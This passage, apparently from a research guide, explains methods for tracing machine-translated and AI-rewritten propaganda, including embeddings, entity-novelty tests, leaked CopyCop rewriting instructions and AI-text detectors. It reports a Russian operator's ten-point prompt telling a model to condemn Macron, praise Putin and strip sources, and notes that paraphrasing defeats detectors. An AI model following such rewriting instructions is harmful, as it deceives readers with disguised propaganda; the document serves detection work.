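A language model trained only to predict text does not automatically place translations close together. *Steering beyond Language* (2026) examines embeddings from such models for 1,500 sentences in 18 languages. On average, the distance from a sentence to its translation was 85.6% of the distance to a different sentence in its own language. With these embeddings, a Russian article might match other Russian articles more closely than its own Spanish translation.

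Developers correct this by training on pairs. They give the model a sentence, its translation and a number of other sentences, and adjust the model until the translation scores highest. A common formula for the error that training tries to reduce is

loss = −ln( e^(s/τ) / Σ e^(sⱼ/τ) )

where *s* is the cosine similarity between the sentence and its translation, and the sum runs over the translation and all the other sentences. The *temperature* τ is a small constant, such as 0.05, that magnifies differences between scores.

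Suppose a Russian sentence scores 0.80 with its Spanish translation and 0.30 with an unrelated Spanish sentence. The fraction is then e^16 / (e^16 + e^6), or 0.99995, and the loss is almost zero, so training barely changes the model. If the developers add a Spanish sentence that says the opposite and scores 0.78, the fraction falls to 0.60 and the loss rises to 0.51. Training now pushes that sentence away from the Russian one. Developers call such sentences *hard negatives*.

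The encoders in the table were trained on different kinds of pairs. LaBSE was trained to pick out translations. The multilingual MPNet model was trained to give a sentence and its translation the embedding that an English encoder gave the English version. E5 and GTE were trained on large collections of related texts and then on search data, in which a question and a page that answers it count as a match. Michail and colleagues observe that the models with this search training did worse on their stricter task. *Benchmarking Cross-Lingual Semantic Alignment in Multilingual Embeddings* (2026) likewise found strong alignment between languages only in models trained on translation pairs or on texts of similar meaning. An encoder that supports many languages may therefore still be poor at matching translations.

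### An encoder trained on news in 54 languages

Hanley and Durumeric (2025), in *Hierarchical Level-Wise News Article Clustering via Multilingual Matryoshka Embeddings*, fine-tuned encoders for news. They started with pairs of articles published in early 2020, which human graders had rated on a four-step scale for whether both covered the same story. They could still recover 24,871 usable articles in ten languages from 37,394 links.

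Hanley and Durumeric then used GPT-4o to produce more training data. The model rewrote each article three times, each time as if for a different website. It also translated a random selection of article pairs into 28 languages each, drawn from a list of 54. Each article in these pairs then had 29 versions, so one pair became 841 (29 × 29). The final collection had 4.1 million pairs. To make the encoders sensitive to names, they also had another model replace the names in 10,000 English articles, and labelled the results "somewhat similar" to the originals instead of "very similar".

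They measured success by the correlation between an encoder's scores and the human ratings, where 1 means the two rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means no relation. Fine-tuning raised the correlation for the base version of multilingual E5 from 0.604 to 0.817 on the original test of 3,958 pairs, and from 0.582 to 0.812 on a larger test covering all 54 languages.

The abstract gives the main result as 0.816 on the original test, but the results table shows that this score comes from the 54-language test. The score is from a second model, whose embeddings also work when cut to their first 192 or 384 numbers, which is useful for grouping articles. With 384 numbers, this model scored 0.792 on the original test.

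When Hanley and Durumeric trained the second model without the synthetic data, its 384-number score rose to 0.835 on the original test and fell to 0.799 on the 54-language test. The larger test consists almost entirely of GPT-4o translations, so some of the gain from synthetic data there may come from the model's familiarity with how GPT-4o translates. That would be a bigger problem for matching articles that people wrote in Burmese or Kazakh than for tracing an operator who also translates with a language model.

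The human ratings also limit what the encoder's scores can show, because graders judged whether two articles covered the same event. Items A and E do, so an encoder that reproduced the ratings perfectly would give the independent newspaper report a high score.

Hanley and Durumeric tested how well each language matched English. They computed the similarity between every two English articles in a test set, did the same for the translations, and correlated the two lists of scores. A correlation of 1 would mean that the articles form the same pattern in both languages. The average was 0.753. Portuguese reached 0.839, Spanish 0.802 and Russian 0.799, but Kannada and Malayalam reached only about 0.61 and Burmese 0.452.

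This measure compares patterns, not positions. The Russian versions of a set of articles could have the same distances from one another as the English versions and still lie some way from them. A threshold that works within English may therefore be too high for English and Russian. The measure also says nothing direct about pairs without English, for which the human ratings give better evidence:

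| Languages of the two articles | Correlation before fine-tuning | Correlation after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish and Italian | 0.615 | 0.866 |
| Spanish and English | 0.698 | 0.859 |
| German and French | 0.466 | 0.803 |
| German and English | 0.586 | 0.693 |
| French and Polish | 0.596 | 0.687 |
| German and Polish | 0.164 | 0.676 |

Before fine-tuning, the base E5 model was nearly useless for matching German with Polish. After similar training, the umT5 encoder scored 0.871 on that pair but only 0.582 on the 54-language test, so a model that is best for one pair can be poor overall. *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about matching translations that involve French, where no model ranked high across all datasets and ranking methods. The human-rated test contains no Russian-Spanish pairs, so it does not measure how well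 the encoder would link A to B.

### Comparing sentences or whole articles

An encoder can produce one embedding for an article or one for each sentence. Comparing whole articles takes much less computation. If one day's 18,000 Pravda articles have 20 sentences each, the sentences form about 65 billion pairs, 400 times as many as the articles do.

The comparison that needs less computation loses detail. *ALEE* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026) tested encoders in more than 275 languages, checking whether they placed a translation closer to the true English text than to a generated near-copy with one change of meaning. Accuracy was about 16% lower for paragraphs than for single sentences, because the unchanged text around the one altered sentence dilutes the difference. Many encoders also read no more than 512 *tokens*, or word pieces, so they ignore anything copied near the end of a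 long article.

Comparing whole articles suits complete translations like B, while comparing sentences is better for outlets that translate a few paragraphs or combine several sources. It works well to select candidates with article embeddings, then use sentence embeddings to find which parts correspond. Developers of translation systems already search for matching sentences this way to collect training data. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) describes placing sentences from many languages in a shared embedding space and pairing those with equivalent meaning.

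### The Slovenian Press Agency

The sentence method has had a large test on real news. The Slovenian Press Agency (STA) has few correspondents abroad, so its journalists write foreign news from the reports of other agencies, under exchange agreements. *Rewrite the News* compares 1,037 of STA's English-language articles with 237,551 articles from 15 foreign agencies in seven languages. They date from October 2023 and February 2025. The researchers proceeded as follows:

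1. They split all articles into sentences and dropped STA sentences that were very short or had no verb, such as "Follow us also on:".
2. They embedded each sentence with a multilingual encoder.
3. They compared each STA sentence with every foreign sentence from the same date and kept pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.6. This gave 8,432 pairs.
4. They removed pairs in which STA had created its article before it received the foreign one, which left 4,004.
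5. For each STA sentence they kept only the earliest foreign match, which left 1,087.

The fourth step, a time filter, removed more than half of the matches. Two agencies that cover the same event independently will produce similar sentences, and STA will sometimes publish first and sometimes second. Many of the 4,004 surviving pairs may therefore be coincidences in the right order, and the paper gives no precision figure for them. The paper's main result is that 52% of STA articles contain reused sentences, but its table lists only 387 articles, or 37%, with matches that passed the time filter.

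According to the paper, only 4.4% of the final pairs were one to one, meaning neither sentence had another partner. In 40.5%, several STA sentences matched one foreign sentence, and in 54.9% there were several on both sides. The researchers conclude that journalists mostly merged and rephrased their sources. But these shares are hard to reconcile with the table, which lists 989 STA sentences and 875 foreign ones in the 1,087 pairs. If those are distinct sentences, at least 467 pairs (43%) must be one to one.

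The 0.6 threshold came from a test on 1,095 pairs of reused Wikipedia passages, some of them machine-translated into the other languages. Sentences in corresponding positions scored 0.59 to 0.69 on average, depending on the language, and sentences in different positions scored 0.35 to 0.37. French had the lowest average for corresponding sentences, just below the threshold, so the program probably missed many reused French sentences. The averages may be too low, because the researchers paired sentences by position and some pairs were unrelated. The non-matching sentences were also easy to reject because, unlike A and E, they did not describe the same event in different words.

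In a second test, on 1,000 English text pairs, real paraphrases scored 0.81 on average and non-paraphrases scored 0.78. In one non-paraphrase pair, a speaker who could "easily believe" something in the original could not believe it in the altered version. A threshold of 0.6 accepts both kinds of pair, so the method can flag related passages but cannot determine whether they agree.

### Reversed claims, changed figures and less common languages

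Operators change details when they translate, by accident or on purpose, and encoders differ in which changes they detect. In the tests by Michail, Psychias and colleagues, an added "not" was the easiest change to detect. Encoders did worse when the change swapped who did what to whom, replaced a word with its opposite, or used a more general term, such as "bird" for "penguin". None of the 14 encoders handled all the examples correctly.

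When Michail, Clematide and Sennrich looked at German and French decoys that differed from the true sentence by one word, replacing a proper noun lowered the score more than replacing any other kind of word. This helps separate similar events in different towns, but it also means a mistranslated name, like the French foreign minister's, which became "column", can lower the score of a real copy.

Figures have very little effect on the similarity score. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) gave 13 encoders 1,000 English questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each with two answers that differed only in the number. The encoders scored the right answer higher 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With three-digit whole numbers, the average was 50.6%. The task requires judging size, which is harder than noticing that two numbers differ, so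 it does not directly measure how much a changed figure lowers the similarity of two articles. These results are still a good reason not to rely on the score to detect changed figures.

This weakness is partly useful for tracing copies, because an operator cannot hide a translation by altering a few numbers. But the encoder will also miss the best evidence in the fertiliser example, the wrong figure of 340 workers. A short program can extract the figures from each article and compare them separately. Russian and Spanish use the same digits, so this works without translation except where numbers are written as words or decimal marks differ.

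Reversed claims are easier to check after translation. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) reports that multilingual language models translate negation reliably, and examines how six of them represent it in English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese. An investigator can therefore translate the closest sentence pairs into one language and have a reader, or a model trained to detect contradictions, check whether the two sentences agree.

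Results are worse for languages with little text online. Across the encoders in *ALEE*, accuracy rose with the amount of training text in a language, with a rank correlation of 0.77 on one set of translations and 0.73 on another. *Less is More* (2026) tested encoders in Armenian, which is relevant here because the Pravda network has a site aimed at Armenia. The test used 185 search queries written for the study and measured how often an encoder returned the right document among its first 20 results. The base version of multilingual E5, which Hanley and Durumeric used as their starting point, did so for 58% of the queries, and the large version for 71%. Peng and colleagues found that most systems did worse in Polish and Turkish, for which the teams had received no training examples.

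Translating first does not always solve this problem, because translation systems are weak in the same languages. *Omnilingual MT* covers 1,600 languages, but in one comparison its score for N'Ko, a West African language, rose only from 13.00 to 13.67 out of 100 after the developers added mined sentence pairs. The score measures overlap with a human translation. For such languages, an investigator needs someone who can read them.

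### From the Russian post to the Spanish copy

An investigator who wants to find Spanish copies of item A can begin with Spanish articles published within three days of it. The program embeds each one whole and ranks them by their similarity to A. It then compares the best candidates with A sentence by sentence. With invented scores, the result might look like this:

| Pair | Whole-article score | Sentences of the Spanish item that match A | Order of the matches | Workers | Cause of the closure |
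|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.91 | 10 of 10 | Same as in A | 340 in both | Sanctions in both |
| A and C | 0.86 | 7 of 7 | Same as in A, with gaps | 340 in both | Sanctions in both |
| A and E | 0.79 | 3 of 12 | Different | 340 and 304 | Sanctions and maintenance |

The whole-article scores of C and E are uncomfortably close, but a sentence-by-sentence comparison distinguishes them. All ten sentences of B match sentences of A in the same order, as in an unedited machine translation. C has the same pattern with two paragraphs missing. Three sentences of E resemble sentences of A because both articles report the closure, the place and the size of the workforce, and one of the three gives a different number.

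The investigator should still set the score that counts as a match using Russian and Spanish news, instead of borrowing the 0.6 threshold from the Slovenian study. Real translations for this test can come from sites that publish the same article in several languages, such as the two that Heppell and colleagues copied. The unrelated pairs should include independent Russian and Spanish reports of the same events, since the program is likely to mistake these for copies. Decoys written by a language model, as in the German and French test, can show whether the encoder detects reversed claims.

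A final check is to translate A into Spanish and compare the result with B by shingles. If the operator used the same translation system, long passages may match word for word, which independent reporting would not explain. A poor match proves little, because the operator may have used a different system or an earlier version of the same one.

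## Recognising articles rewritten by a language model

Item D of the fertiliser example is a French rewrite of item C, and a search for shared wording fails to link them even after translation. A five-word shingle survives a rewrite only if all five words stay in place. If a model keeps 80% of an article's words and scatters its changes at random, 0.8⁵, or 33%, of the shingles survive, and the Jaccard similarity falls to 0.33/(2 − 0.33), or 0.20. The similarity would stay above a threshold of 0.6 only if the model kept about 94% of the words.

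Language models change an article's wording far more than light editing does. Metales and colleagues had phi4, Llama 3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each retell the same 200 English articles as a different newspaper would, keeping every fact, name and number. The shingle program that had linked 92% of lightly edited reprints linked none of these 600 rewrites. Their median similarity to the originals was 0.04 for phi4 and 0.06 for the other two models. Rewriting changes the content much less than the wording. In *SlopShape* (2026), models reworded 1,450 of their own blog posts. On average, 73% of a post's 13-word sequences disappeared, but 98.2% of the posts kept every claim.

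An investigator may want to establish that a language model wrote item D, that D derives from item C, and that a particular operator published D. None of these implies another. A newspaper could use a model to write up the company's own notice, an editor could reword item C by hand, and two unrelated operators could download the same model.

### Names and figures that survive a rewrite

A rewrite usually keeps the names and numbers of its source. A reporter who covers the same event independently tends to bring in new ones, such as another witness or a different figure. Metales and colleagues built a test on this difference. For an earlier article *o* and a later article *r*, the *novelty* of the later one is

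N(r | o) = |E(r) ∖ E(o)| / |E(r)|

where E is the set of distinct names, places, dates, numbers and quotations in an article's first 2,500 characters. The top of the fraction counts the items in the later article that are absent from the earlier one, and the bottom counts all the items in the later article. If the result is below 0.4, the program flags the later article as a copy.

Items count as the same only if they match exactly, which causes trouble across languages. Suppose that the program finds eight items in D:

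| Item in D (French) | Counterpart in C (Spanish) | New without translation? | New after translating both into English? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's name | Identical | No | No |
| The town's name | Identical | No | No |
| 340 | 340 | No | No |
| Espagne | España | Yes | No |
| Union européenne | Unión Europea | Yes | No |
| Russie | Rusia | Yes | No |
| lundi | lunes | Yes | No |
| France | None | Yes | Yes |
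| **Novelty** | | **5/8 = 0.63** | **1/8 = 0.13** |

The program treats D as an independent report without translation, but flags it as a copy after translation. If item E, the local newspaper's report, has ten details and shares only the company, the town, the country and the day with item A, its novelty is 6/10, or 0.6, and the program correctly does not flag it.

The test does not show which version the operator used. Items A and B contain everything in C, so D scores at least as low against them as against C.

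Shortening an article does not prevent a match, because the formula ignores items that the later article leaves out. This helps with rewrites by language models, which often drop names. In *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026), rewrites of 50 entertainment articles were 40% shorter than the originals on average and kept only about half of the named entities.

The test counts names and figures but not what the article says about them, so it cannot distinguish "the minister confirmed" from "the minister denied". It is also unreliable for very short posts. If a post has only three items, one added name raises the novelty by a third, and a post with no items automatically scores 0 and counts as a copy.

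### How well the test works

Metales and colleagues needed real pairs of independent reports to measure false alarms. Without seeing the program's scores, two of them labelled 250 pairs of articles that seemed to cover the same event, and kept the 225 on which they agreed. Of these, 100 were independent reports. In another 63, both articles came from the same source, for example because two journalists had each reworked one agency story or press release. The table gives the results for the phi4 rewrites and these two groups. For the rewrites in the third column, the researchers told phi4 to add three or four plausible invented details so that each would read like independent reporting.

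| Novelty threshold | Plain rewrites caught | Rewrites with invented details caught | Independent reports wrongly flagged | Ordinary same-source articles found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 45% | 15% | 0 of 100 | 6% |
| 0.3 | 76% | 47% | 0 of 100 | 11% |
| **0.4** | **91%** | **74%** | **1 of 100** | **17%** |
| 0.5 | 95% | 86% | 5 of 100 | 30% |

They had fixed the threshold of 0.4 before the first run, so they did not tune it to these results. At that threshold the test also caught 90% of the Gemini rewrites and 81% of the Llama ones. The rate of one false alarm in 100 comes from a small sample, and the true rate could be as high as 5%. Leaving out the 25 disputed pairs probably also removed some of the hardest cases.

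The last column shows the test's main weakness. Journalists who rework an agency story usually add names and figures of their own, so the test misses five out of six of these articles. Shingle matching does better here because some journalists keep long passages of the source. An investigator should run both programs and not take a high novelty score as proof that a report is independent.

Embeddings are the obvious alternative, since they compare meaning. Metales and colleagues set each method's threshold at the point where it flagged 5% of a comparison set of 167 pairs, and then measured how many phi4 rewrites it caught:

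| Method | Plain rewrites caught | Rewrites with invented details caught |
|---|---|---|
| Names and figures only | 91% | 78% |
| Names, figures and quotations | 91% | 68% |
| GTE-large embeddings | 75% | 63% |
| Word counts, weighted towards rare words | 64% | 55% |
| Gemini embeddings | 61% | 42% |
| Five-word shingles | 6% | 11% |

Including quotations did not improve the test, and it made the test worse at handling invented details because every invented quotation counts as new. The embeddings did less well because independent reports of an event scored almost the same as rewrites. Items A and E caused the same problem in the search for translations.

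The table probably exaggerates the gap, though. A program chose the comparison pairs, and when the researchers checked 40 by hand, only 11 were independent reports of the same event. They then repeated the comparison with the 100 hand-labelled independent pairs. A randomly chosen rewrite looked more like a copy than a randomly chosen independent report 98% of the time with the entity test and 97% with the Gemini embeddings, a difference that could be due to chance.

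Operators often publish many versions of one article, which gives the investigator more chances to find a match. Metales and colleagues generated ten phi4 rewrites of each of 20 articles and linked a rewrite if it matched the original or any rewrite already linked. The test missed 6% of the plain rewrites and 20% of those with invented details. The misses clustered in a few of the 20 groups, so some originals seem much easier to disguise than others. The experiment used only one model.

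All these experiments used English articles. Nobody has measured how well the test works on translated pairs such as C and D, where every mistranslated name would count as new. An investigator should translate both articles with the same system before comparing their names and figures, and measure the false-alarm rate again for each pair of languages.

### Instructions left in CopyCop articles

The best public evidence on how a real operator rewrites articles comes from CopyCop, a Russian network of websites that pose as news outlets. By June 2024 it was using generative AI to plagiarise mainstream articles and give them a pro-Russian slant, according to Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders* (2024). The sites also spread material for Storm-1516, a Russian operation that VIGINUM traces back to at least August 2023.

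For *Propaganda Forensics*, Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026) collected 2,646 French articles from 84 of the CopyCop sites, a set they call PROPAGIA. For comparison, they took 2,385 articles on similar topics from 12 titles made available by the group that owns the newspaper *Ouest-France*. Both sets cover December 2024 to December 2025. The CopyCop sites were already going offline during the collection, so PROPAGIA contains what was still reachable rather than a designed sample.

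They had a language model, Qwen3.6-35B, read every CopyCop article and look for traces of the instructions behind it. It flagged 238 articles, about 9% of the total, on 50 of the 84 sites:

- In 115 articles, the writing model commented on its own task, for example by noting that the original article did not mention Macron.
- In 81 articles, mostly on one site, it claimed an identity, such as an expert with over 30 years of experience.
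- In 42 articles, English fragments appeared in the French text.

These counts are approximate because the researchers did not check the flags against human judgements. The English fragments are the weakest category. One example is an invitation to subscribe to the latest posts by email, which is also the standard wording of WordPress newsletter forms, so the site's software may have added it.

The most informative trace is a checklist at the top of an article about Ghislaine Maxwell, in which the model reported how it had followed ten instructions. In outline, they were:

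1. Extract the text of the article.
2. Rewrite it in French.
3. Change the wording but keep the essence and the people.
4. Leave out other media.
5. Condemn Emmanuel Macron.
6. Condemn Volodymyr Zelensky.
7. Condemn Ukraine's military leadership.
8. Dwell on France's economic problems, if the article mentions them.
9. Present Vladimir Putin positively.
10. Do not write about people who are not in the source.

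The checklist is direct evidence that a model wrote the article from an existing text. It lists some of the references the model removed, including the magazine *Le Point*, which gives an investigator a place to look for the source. It shows a political purpose but doesn't identify the operator. If two sites published the same unusual instructions, that would be strong evidence of a shared production process, because no news agency distributes such text.

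The instructions also affect the entity test. The fourth instruction removes the credits that would lead back to a source. The tenth should keep novelty low, but the instructions on Macron, Zelensky and Putin raise it. If the operator's model had added those three names and Ukraine to item D, five of its 12 items would be new, and its novelty would be 0.42, just above the threshold. An investigator could avoid this increase by first removing names that appear in a large share of a site's articles, as Metales and colleagues did with boilerplate lines. Nobody has tested this, and Icard and colleagues did not measure how closely the articles follow the tenth instruction.

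A single checklist cannot show that the operator used the same instructions for all 2,646 articles. Icard and colleagues therefore compared the two collections for the effects that such instructions would have:

| Measure | CopyCop articles | *Ouest-France* group articles |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences that contain a quotation, on average | 11% | 32% |
| Articles that share over half their sentences with another article | About 10% | 2.5% |
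| Subjectivity score, from 0 to 1 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Objectivity score, from 0 to 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 |

The tone of the CopyCop articles also became more negative towards the end, as one would expect if the model attached condemnations to an existing report. These results fit the instructions but do not prove that the instructions caused them. Human-written propaganda may also have few quotations and many opinions, and the researchers acknowledge that their comparison cannot separate the effect of the model from that of the political purpose.

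Rewriting hides the link between a CopyCop article and its source, but about one CopyCop article in ten still repeats most of another CopyCop article word for word. Shingle matching can therefore connect some articles within a network even when it fails to find their sources.

### Naming the model by having it rewrite the text

Recorded Future (2025) reported that CopyCop's operators run their own uncensored models based on Llama 3, which Meta released for anyone to download. Icard and colleagues tested this with RAIDAR, a method that other researchers introduced in 2024. It relies on the idea that a model asked to improve a text changes less if a model wrote it than if a person did. The amount of change is the *Levenshtein distance*, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. The similarity score is

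1 − (Levenshtein distance) / (length of the longer text)

Turning "closed" into "closes" takes one substitution in six characters, so the score is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. A score of 1 means the model changed nothing.

Icard and colleagues tested seven models, including three that Recorded Future considered most likely to have been used by CopyCop and four that were not suspected. Each model rewrote about 5,000 articles from the two collections seven times, with prompts such as "Polish this text in French", and the researchers averaged the scores. If CopyCop used a given model, that model should change the CopyCop articles less than the newspaper articles.

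| Rewriting model | Did Recorded Future suspect it? | Which articles it changed less |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Yes | CopyCop |
| Dolphin (Llama 3 with refusals removed) | Yes | CopyCop |
| Lexi (Llama 3 with refusals removed) | Yes | CopyCop |
| Mistral-7B | No | CopyCop, by the widest margin |
| Zephyr-7B (built on Mistral) | No | CopyCop |
| Qwen2-7B | No | No significant difference |
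| Gemma-2-9B | No | Newspapers |

All three suspected models behaved as predicted, but so did Mistral and Zephyr. The result is compatible with Recorded Future's account but does not single out Llama 3. Icard and colleagues conclude that the operators probably used Llama 3 models and possibly Mistral ones as well. Alternatively, the Llama and Mistral models may respond alike to machine-written French, whichever model produced it.

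The method is also of little use for judging individual articles. The collection an article came from explained only about 2% of the variation in articles' average scores. A difference that small is detectable across 5,000 articles, but it could not settle whether a model wrote item D. The method can rank only the models the investigator tries, and each one took about 95 hours on a high-end graphics processor.

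Results are more discouraging in tests where the true author of each text is known. Roy, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Dataset for Human vs. AI Generated Text Detection*, had six models write articles from the abstracts of *New York Times* stories. They then had each candidate model rewrite the texts, and named the one that made the fewest changes as the author. This method identified the right model for 5% of the texts, while random guessing would be right for about 17%. One likely reason is that some models edit everything lightly, so they make the fewest changes whichever model wrote the text. Icard and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing each model's changes to one collection with the same model's changes to the other.

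Classifiers that learn from labelled examples do much better. *Findings of the Counter Turing Test* (Roy, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports a competition on the same data in which the best of 11 teams reached an F1 of 0.95 at identifying which model wrote a text, and the median team reached 0.57. But the teams had training examples from all six models, all about the same newspaper's stories, whereas an investigator rarely has labelled output from an operator's privately modified model.

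Even correctly identifying the source of the text would reveal only a model family, and anyone can use Llama 3. Sharing a model links two sites about as weakly as sharing a brand of publishing software. VIGINUM and Recorded Future connected the 84 sites to Storm-1516 through their investigations, not through the style of the articles.

### Detecting machine-written text in several languages

Most articles contain no leaked instructions, so investigators may use programs that estimate from the text alone whether a model wrote it. Readers are a poor substitute for these programs, as Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) found in *Can Humans Tell?* that people cannot reliably distinguish news written by models from news written by people, and that their accuracy declined after about 30 articles.

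Some programs are classifiers trained on labelled examples, while others need no such training and use statistics, such as how predictable each word is to a language model. *DetectRL-X* (Wu, Liu et al., 2026) compared 12 of these programs in eight languages, including French, Spanish and Russian. Classifiers did best. The table shows the F1 scores, out of 100, of one of the two strongest, based on the multilingual model mDeBERTa. In the three-way task, it also had to recognise human articles that a model had polished, expanded or condensed.

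| Test material | Human or machine | Human, machine or human text edited by a model |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training data | 99.96 | 96.8 |
| New kinds of text | 96.0 | 79.2 |
| New languages | 97.6 | 76.3 |
| Paraphrased text | 73.4 | 85.3 |

The near-perfect scores apply only to text similar to the classifier's training data. Paraphrasing cut the score by more than 26 points on the two-way task, and an operator can paraphrase an article with a single extra prompt. The three-way task is closer to CopyCop's method, which starts from an article that a journalist may have written, but it is also the task on which the classifier performed worst with new languages and new kinds of text. Item B raises a similar difficulty, because if a person wrote the Russian post, its machine translation is neither human writing nor a model's own composition.

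Detectors trained on English often fail on other languages. Macko and Kopal (2025), in *CEAID*, found that detectors fine-tuned on Central European languages did best in those languages and were harder to fool with disguised text. Ozaman (2026), in *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, tested five popular English-trained detectors on Kazakh passages that provably predate ChatGPT. One flagged 81.4% of them as machine-written. After Ozaman reset the thresholds to flag only about 1% of human passages, none caught more than 1.3% of the machine text.

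Ozaman's own detector, trained on Kazakh, wrongly flagged 0.9% of human-written passages and caught 85.2% of the text from models it had seen in training. It caught only 61.3% of the text from two Kazakh models it had not seen. Both derive from Llama 3.1, a close relative of the models CopyCop reportedly uses. These figures may be optimistic, because Ozaman chose the detector's settings after seeing test results.

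Detectors that work by rewriting a text also vary in accuracy between languages. Kumar, Agrahari and Singh (2026) tested one of these, RAIDAR, in *Learning Transformation-Induced Representational Differences for Multilingual AI-Generated Text Detection*. Its accuracy at telling human from machine text was 71% in Korean, about 76% in Hindi, 82% in English and 86% in Arabic. Their own method, which compares embeddings of a text before and after several kinds of rewriting, was 99% accurate on Hindi. Its accuracy fell to 87% when they changed the rewriting model after training, and to 84% when the texts also came from models absent from the training data.

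*Luminol-AIDetect* (2026) reports much better results with a method that measures how predictable a text is to a language model before and after shuffling. Across 18 languages, the method made almost no false alarms and missed 8.7% of machine-written texts on average, though the miss rate varied widely between languages. The test did not include articles that a model had rewritten from a human source.

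Detectors may also wrongly flag human writing more often when the text is short. A classifier that Ozaman trained on Kazakh flagged 7.6% of full-length human passages, but 24.4% of similar passages cut to 50 words. The Telegram post in the fertiliser example has 150 words, and many real posts are far shorter. Before running a detector on item D, an investigator should test it on French news articles of about the same length, published by journalists before the end of 2022, and set the threshold from those results.

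## Grouping articles by story and narrative

Word overlap, embeddings and lists of names all rely on something that a copy keeps from its original. Two articles may promote the same narrative without sharing anything of this kind. Suppose that a month after the fertiliser plant closes, a German columnist writes about heating bills and concludes that sanctions hurt only those who impose them. The column shares an interpretation with item A but no sentence, event or source, so the methods described so far would rightly leave the two unconnected.

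A *story* is narrower and consists of the reports of one event or claim, from any source. All five items of the example therefore belong to one story, including E, the independent newspaper report. Sorting by story shows who covered an event, while sorting by narrative shows which interpretations a group of outlets keeps promoting.

In *clustering*, software groups similar articles without predefined categories. In *classification*, investigators first list the narratives, then people or software check each article against the list. Clustering works well for grouping articles by story, but grouping them by narrative usually requires a list.

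### Clustering by theme, topic and story

Hanley and Durumeric designed a clustering method for the second of their two encoders, the one whose embeddings still work when cut short. Each embedding has 768 numbers. Training makes the first 192 sufficient to judge whether two articles share a broad theme and the first 384 sufficient for a narrower topic, while the full list serves to recognise the same event. The program uses them in that order:

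1. It treats every article as a cluster of one and compares the clusters by their first 192 numbers. Whenever two clusters are each other's nearest neighbour, it merges them.
2. It represents each merged cluster by the average of its articles and repeats the merging until no two clusters are more similar than a set threshold. The clusters are now themes.
3. Within each theme, it repeats the process with 384 numbers and a second threshold, which gives topics.
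4. Within each topic, it repeats the process with all 768 numbers and a third threshold, which gives stories.

Some older methods, such as k-means, require the user to specify the number of clusters, which nobody knows for a day's news. Here the thresholds determine the number. Hanley and Durumeric picked the thresholds that gave the highest F1 on labelled articles they had set aside. However, if two reports of one event land in different themes at the start, the later steps cannot reunite them.

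They compared the method with BERTopic, a widely used program that compresses the embeddings and then looks for dense regions among them. Both programs received the same embeddings, so the differences in F1 come from the grouping:

| What the program had to group | BERTopic | Level-wise clustering |
|---|---|---|
| Articles with the same theme | 0.819 | 0.849 |
| Articles on the same topic | 0.738 | 0.816 |
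| Articles on the same story | 0.608 | 0.795 |

The advantage is largest for stories, the level an investigator would use most. But the thresholds and test articles came from the same dataset, so a collection of Telegram posts would need its own thresholds.

The larger groups are less useful for tracking narratives. When Hanley and Durumeric clustered the BBC's articles from 2023, the largest story, about a nurses' strike ballot, had 139 articles. The largest theme had 3,339, and its keywords were "says", "uk", "government", "new" and "police". These words indicate a subject but no interpretation of it. Rizgelienė, Marcinkevičius and Plikynas (2026), in *Dual-input deep learning–based approach for propaganda narratives detection*, give this as the main weakness of clustering, which picks up shared topics but not manipulative intent or argument structure. An article defending sanctions would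 probably land in the same cluster as one attacking them. The column on heating bills would join item A only in a theme broad enough to include most energy news.

### Adding each article's attitude

One remedy is *stance detection*, in which a model decides whether a text is for, against or neutral towards a subject. *Tracking and Identifying International Propaganda and Influence Networks Online* (Hanley, 2025) describes a system that applies stance detection and clustering to articles from more than 40,000 news websites. Hanley rebuilds the list of sites every three months and crawls them daily. The software groups the articles, a language model summarises each group, and another program extracts keywords from the group. The stance model then rates each article's attitude to those keywords, and a final step infers paths between sites.

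The ratings can show changes over time. Hanley found that attitudes to artificial intelligence in online newspapers began to polarise in December 2022. *The Hollywood Reporter*'s site was the most negative, largely because of what AI might do to writers and actors. The same method could separate articles that defend sanctions from those that attack them.

But when Hanley described the system, the stance model covered only English, while the embeddings covered 54 languages. An investigator would have to translate items A to E before using the stance model. Hanley's short account also gives no accuracy figures for the stance ratings. Even a perfect rating would not distinguish between narratives that share a stance, since one writer may oppose sanctions because they are too weak to stop a war and another because they raise prices at home.

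### Checking articles against a list of narratives

*PolyNarrative* (Nikolaidis, Stefanovitch and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed public list of narratives. Its definition of a narrative includes claims that an article only implies. Media analysts developed the list from two existing ones by adding, splitting and merging entries. It has 21 narratives, 11 on the war in Ukraine and 10 on climate change, divided into 74 sub-narratives such as "Ukraine is a puppet of the West".

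Annotators then labelled almost 1,500 articles in Bulgarian, English, Portuguese and Russian, paragraph by paragraph. This matters because a narrative may take up very little of an article. For example, the claim that Western sanctions will backfire could run through a whole financial report, or appear only at the end of an opinion piece about the army. More than half of the articles on the war received several labels.

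Two annotators read each article, and a third person settled their disagreements. Nikolaidis and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.571 for narratives and 0.480 for sub-narratives, both below the commonly recommended minimum of 0.667. Of the disagreements about sub-narratives, 67% were between two entries under the same narrative. "Ukraine is a puppet of the West" was so hard to distinguish from a claim that the West cares only about its own interests in Ukraine that the guidelines needed an extra rule. Annotators chose the first if Ukraine was the subject of the passage and the second if the West was.

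*SemEval 2025 Task 10* (Piskorski, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2025) used the same list for a competition and added Hindi. The table compares the annotators' agreement in PolyNarrative with the best team's results for each language, as reported in *Irapuarani at SemEval-2025 Task 10* (Assis, de Azevedo and colleagues, 2025). The scores are F1, calculated for each article and then averaged.

| Language | Agreement on narratives | Agreement on sub-narratives | Best F1, narratives | Best F1, sub-narratives |
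|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgarian | 0.736 | 0.642 | 0.631 | 0.460 |
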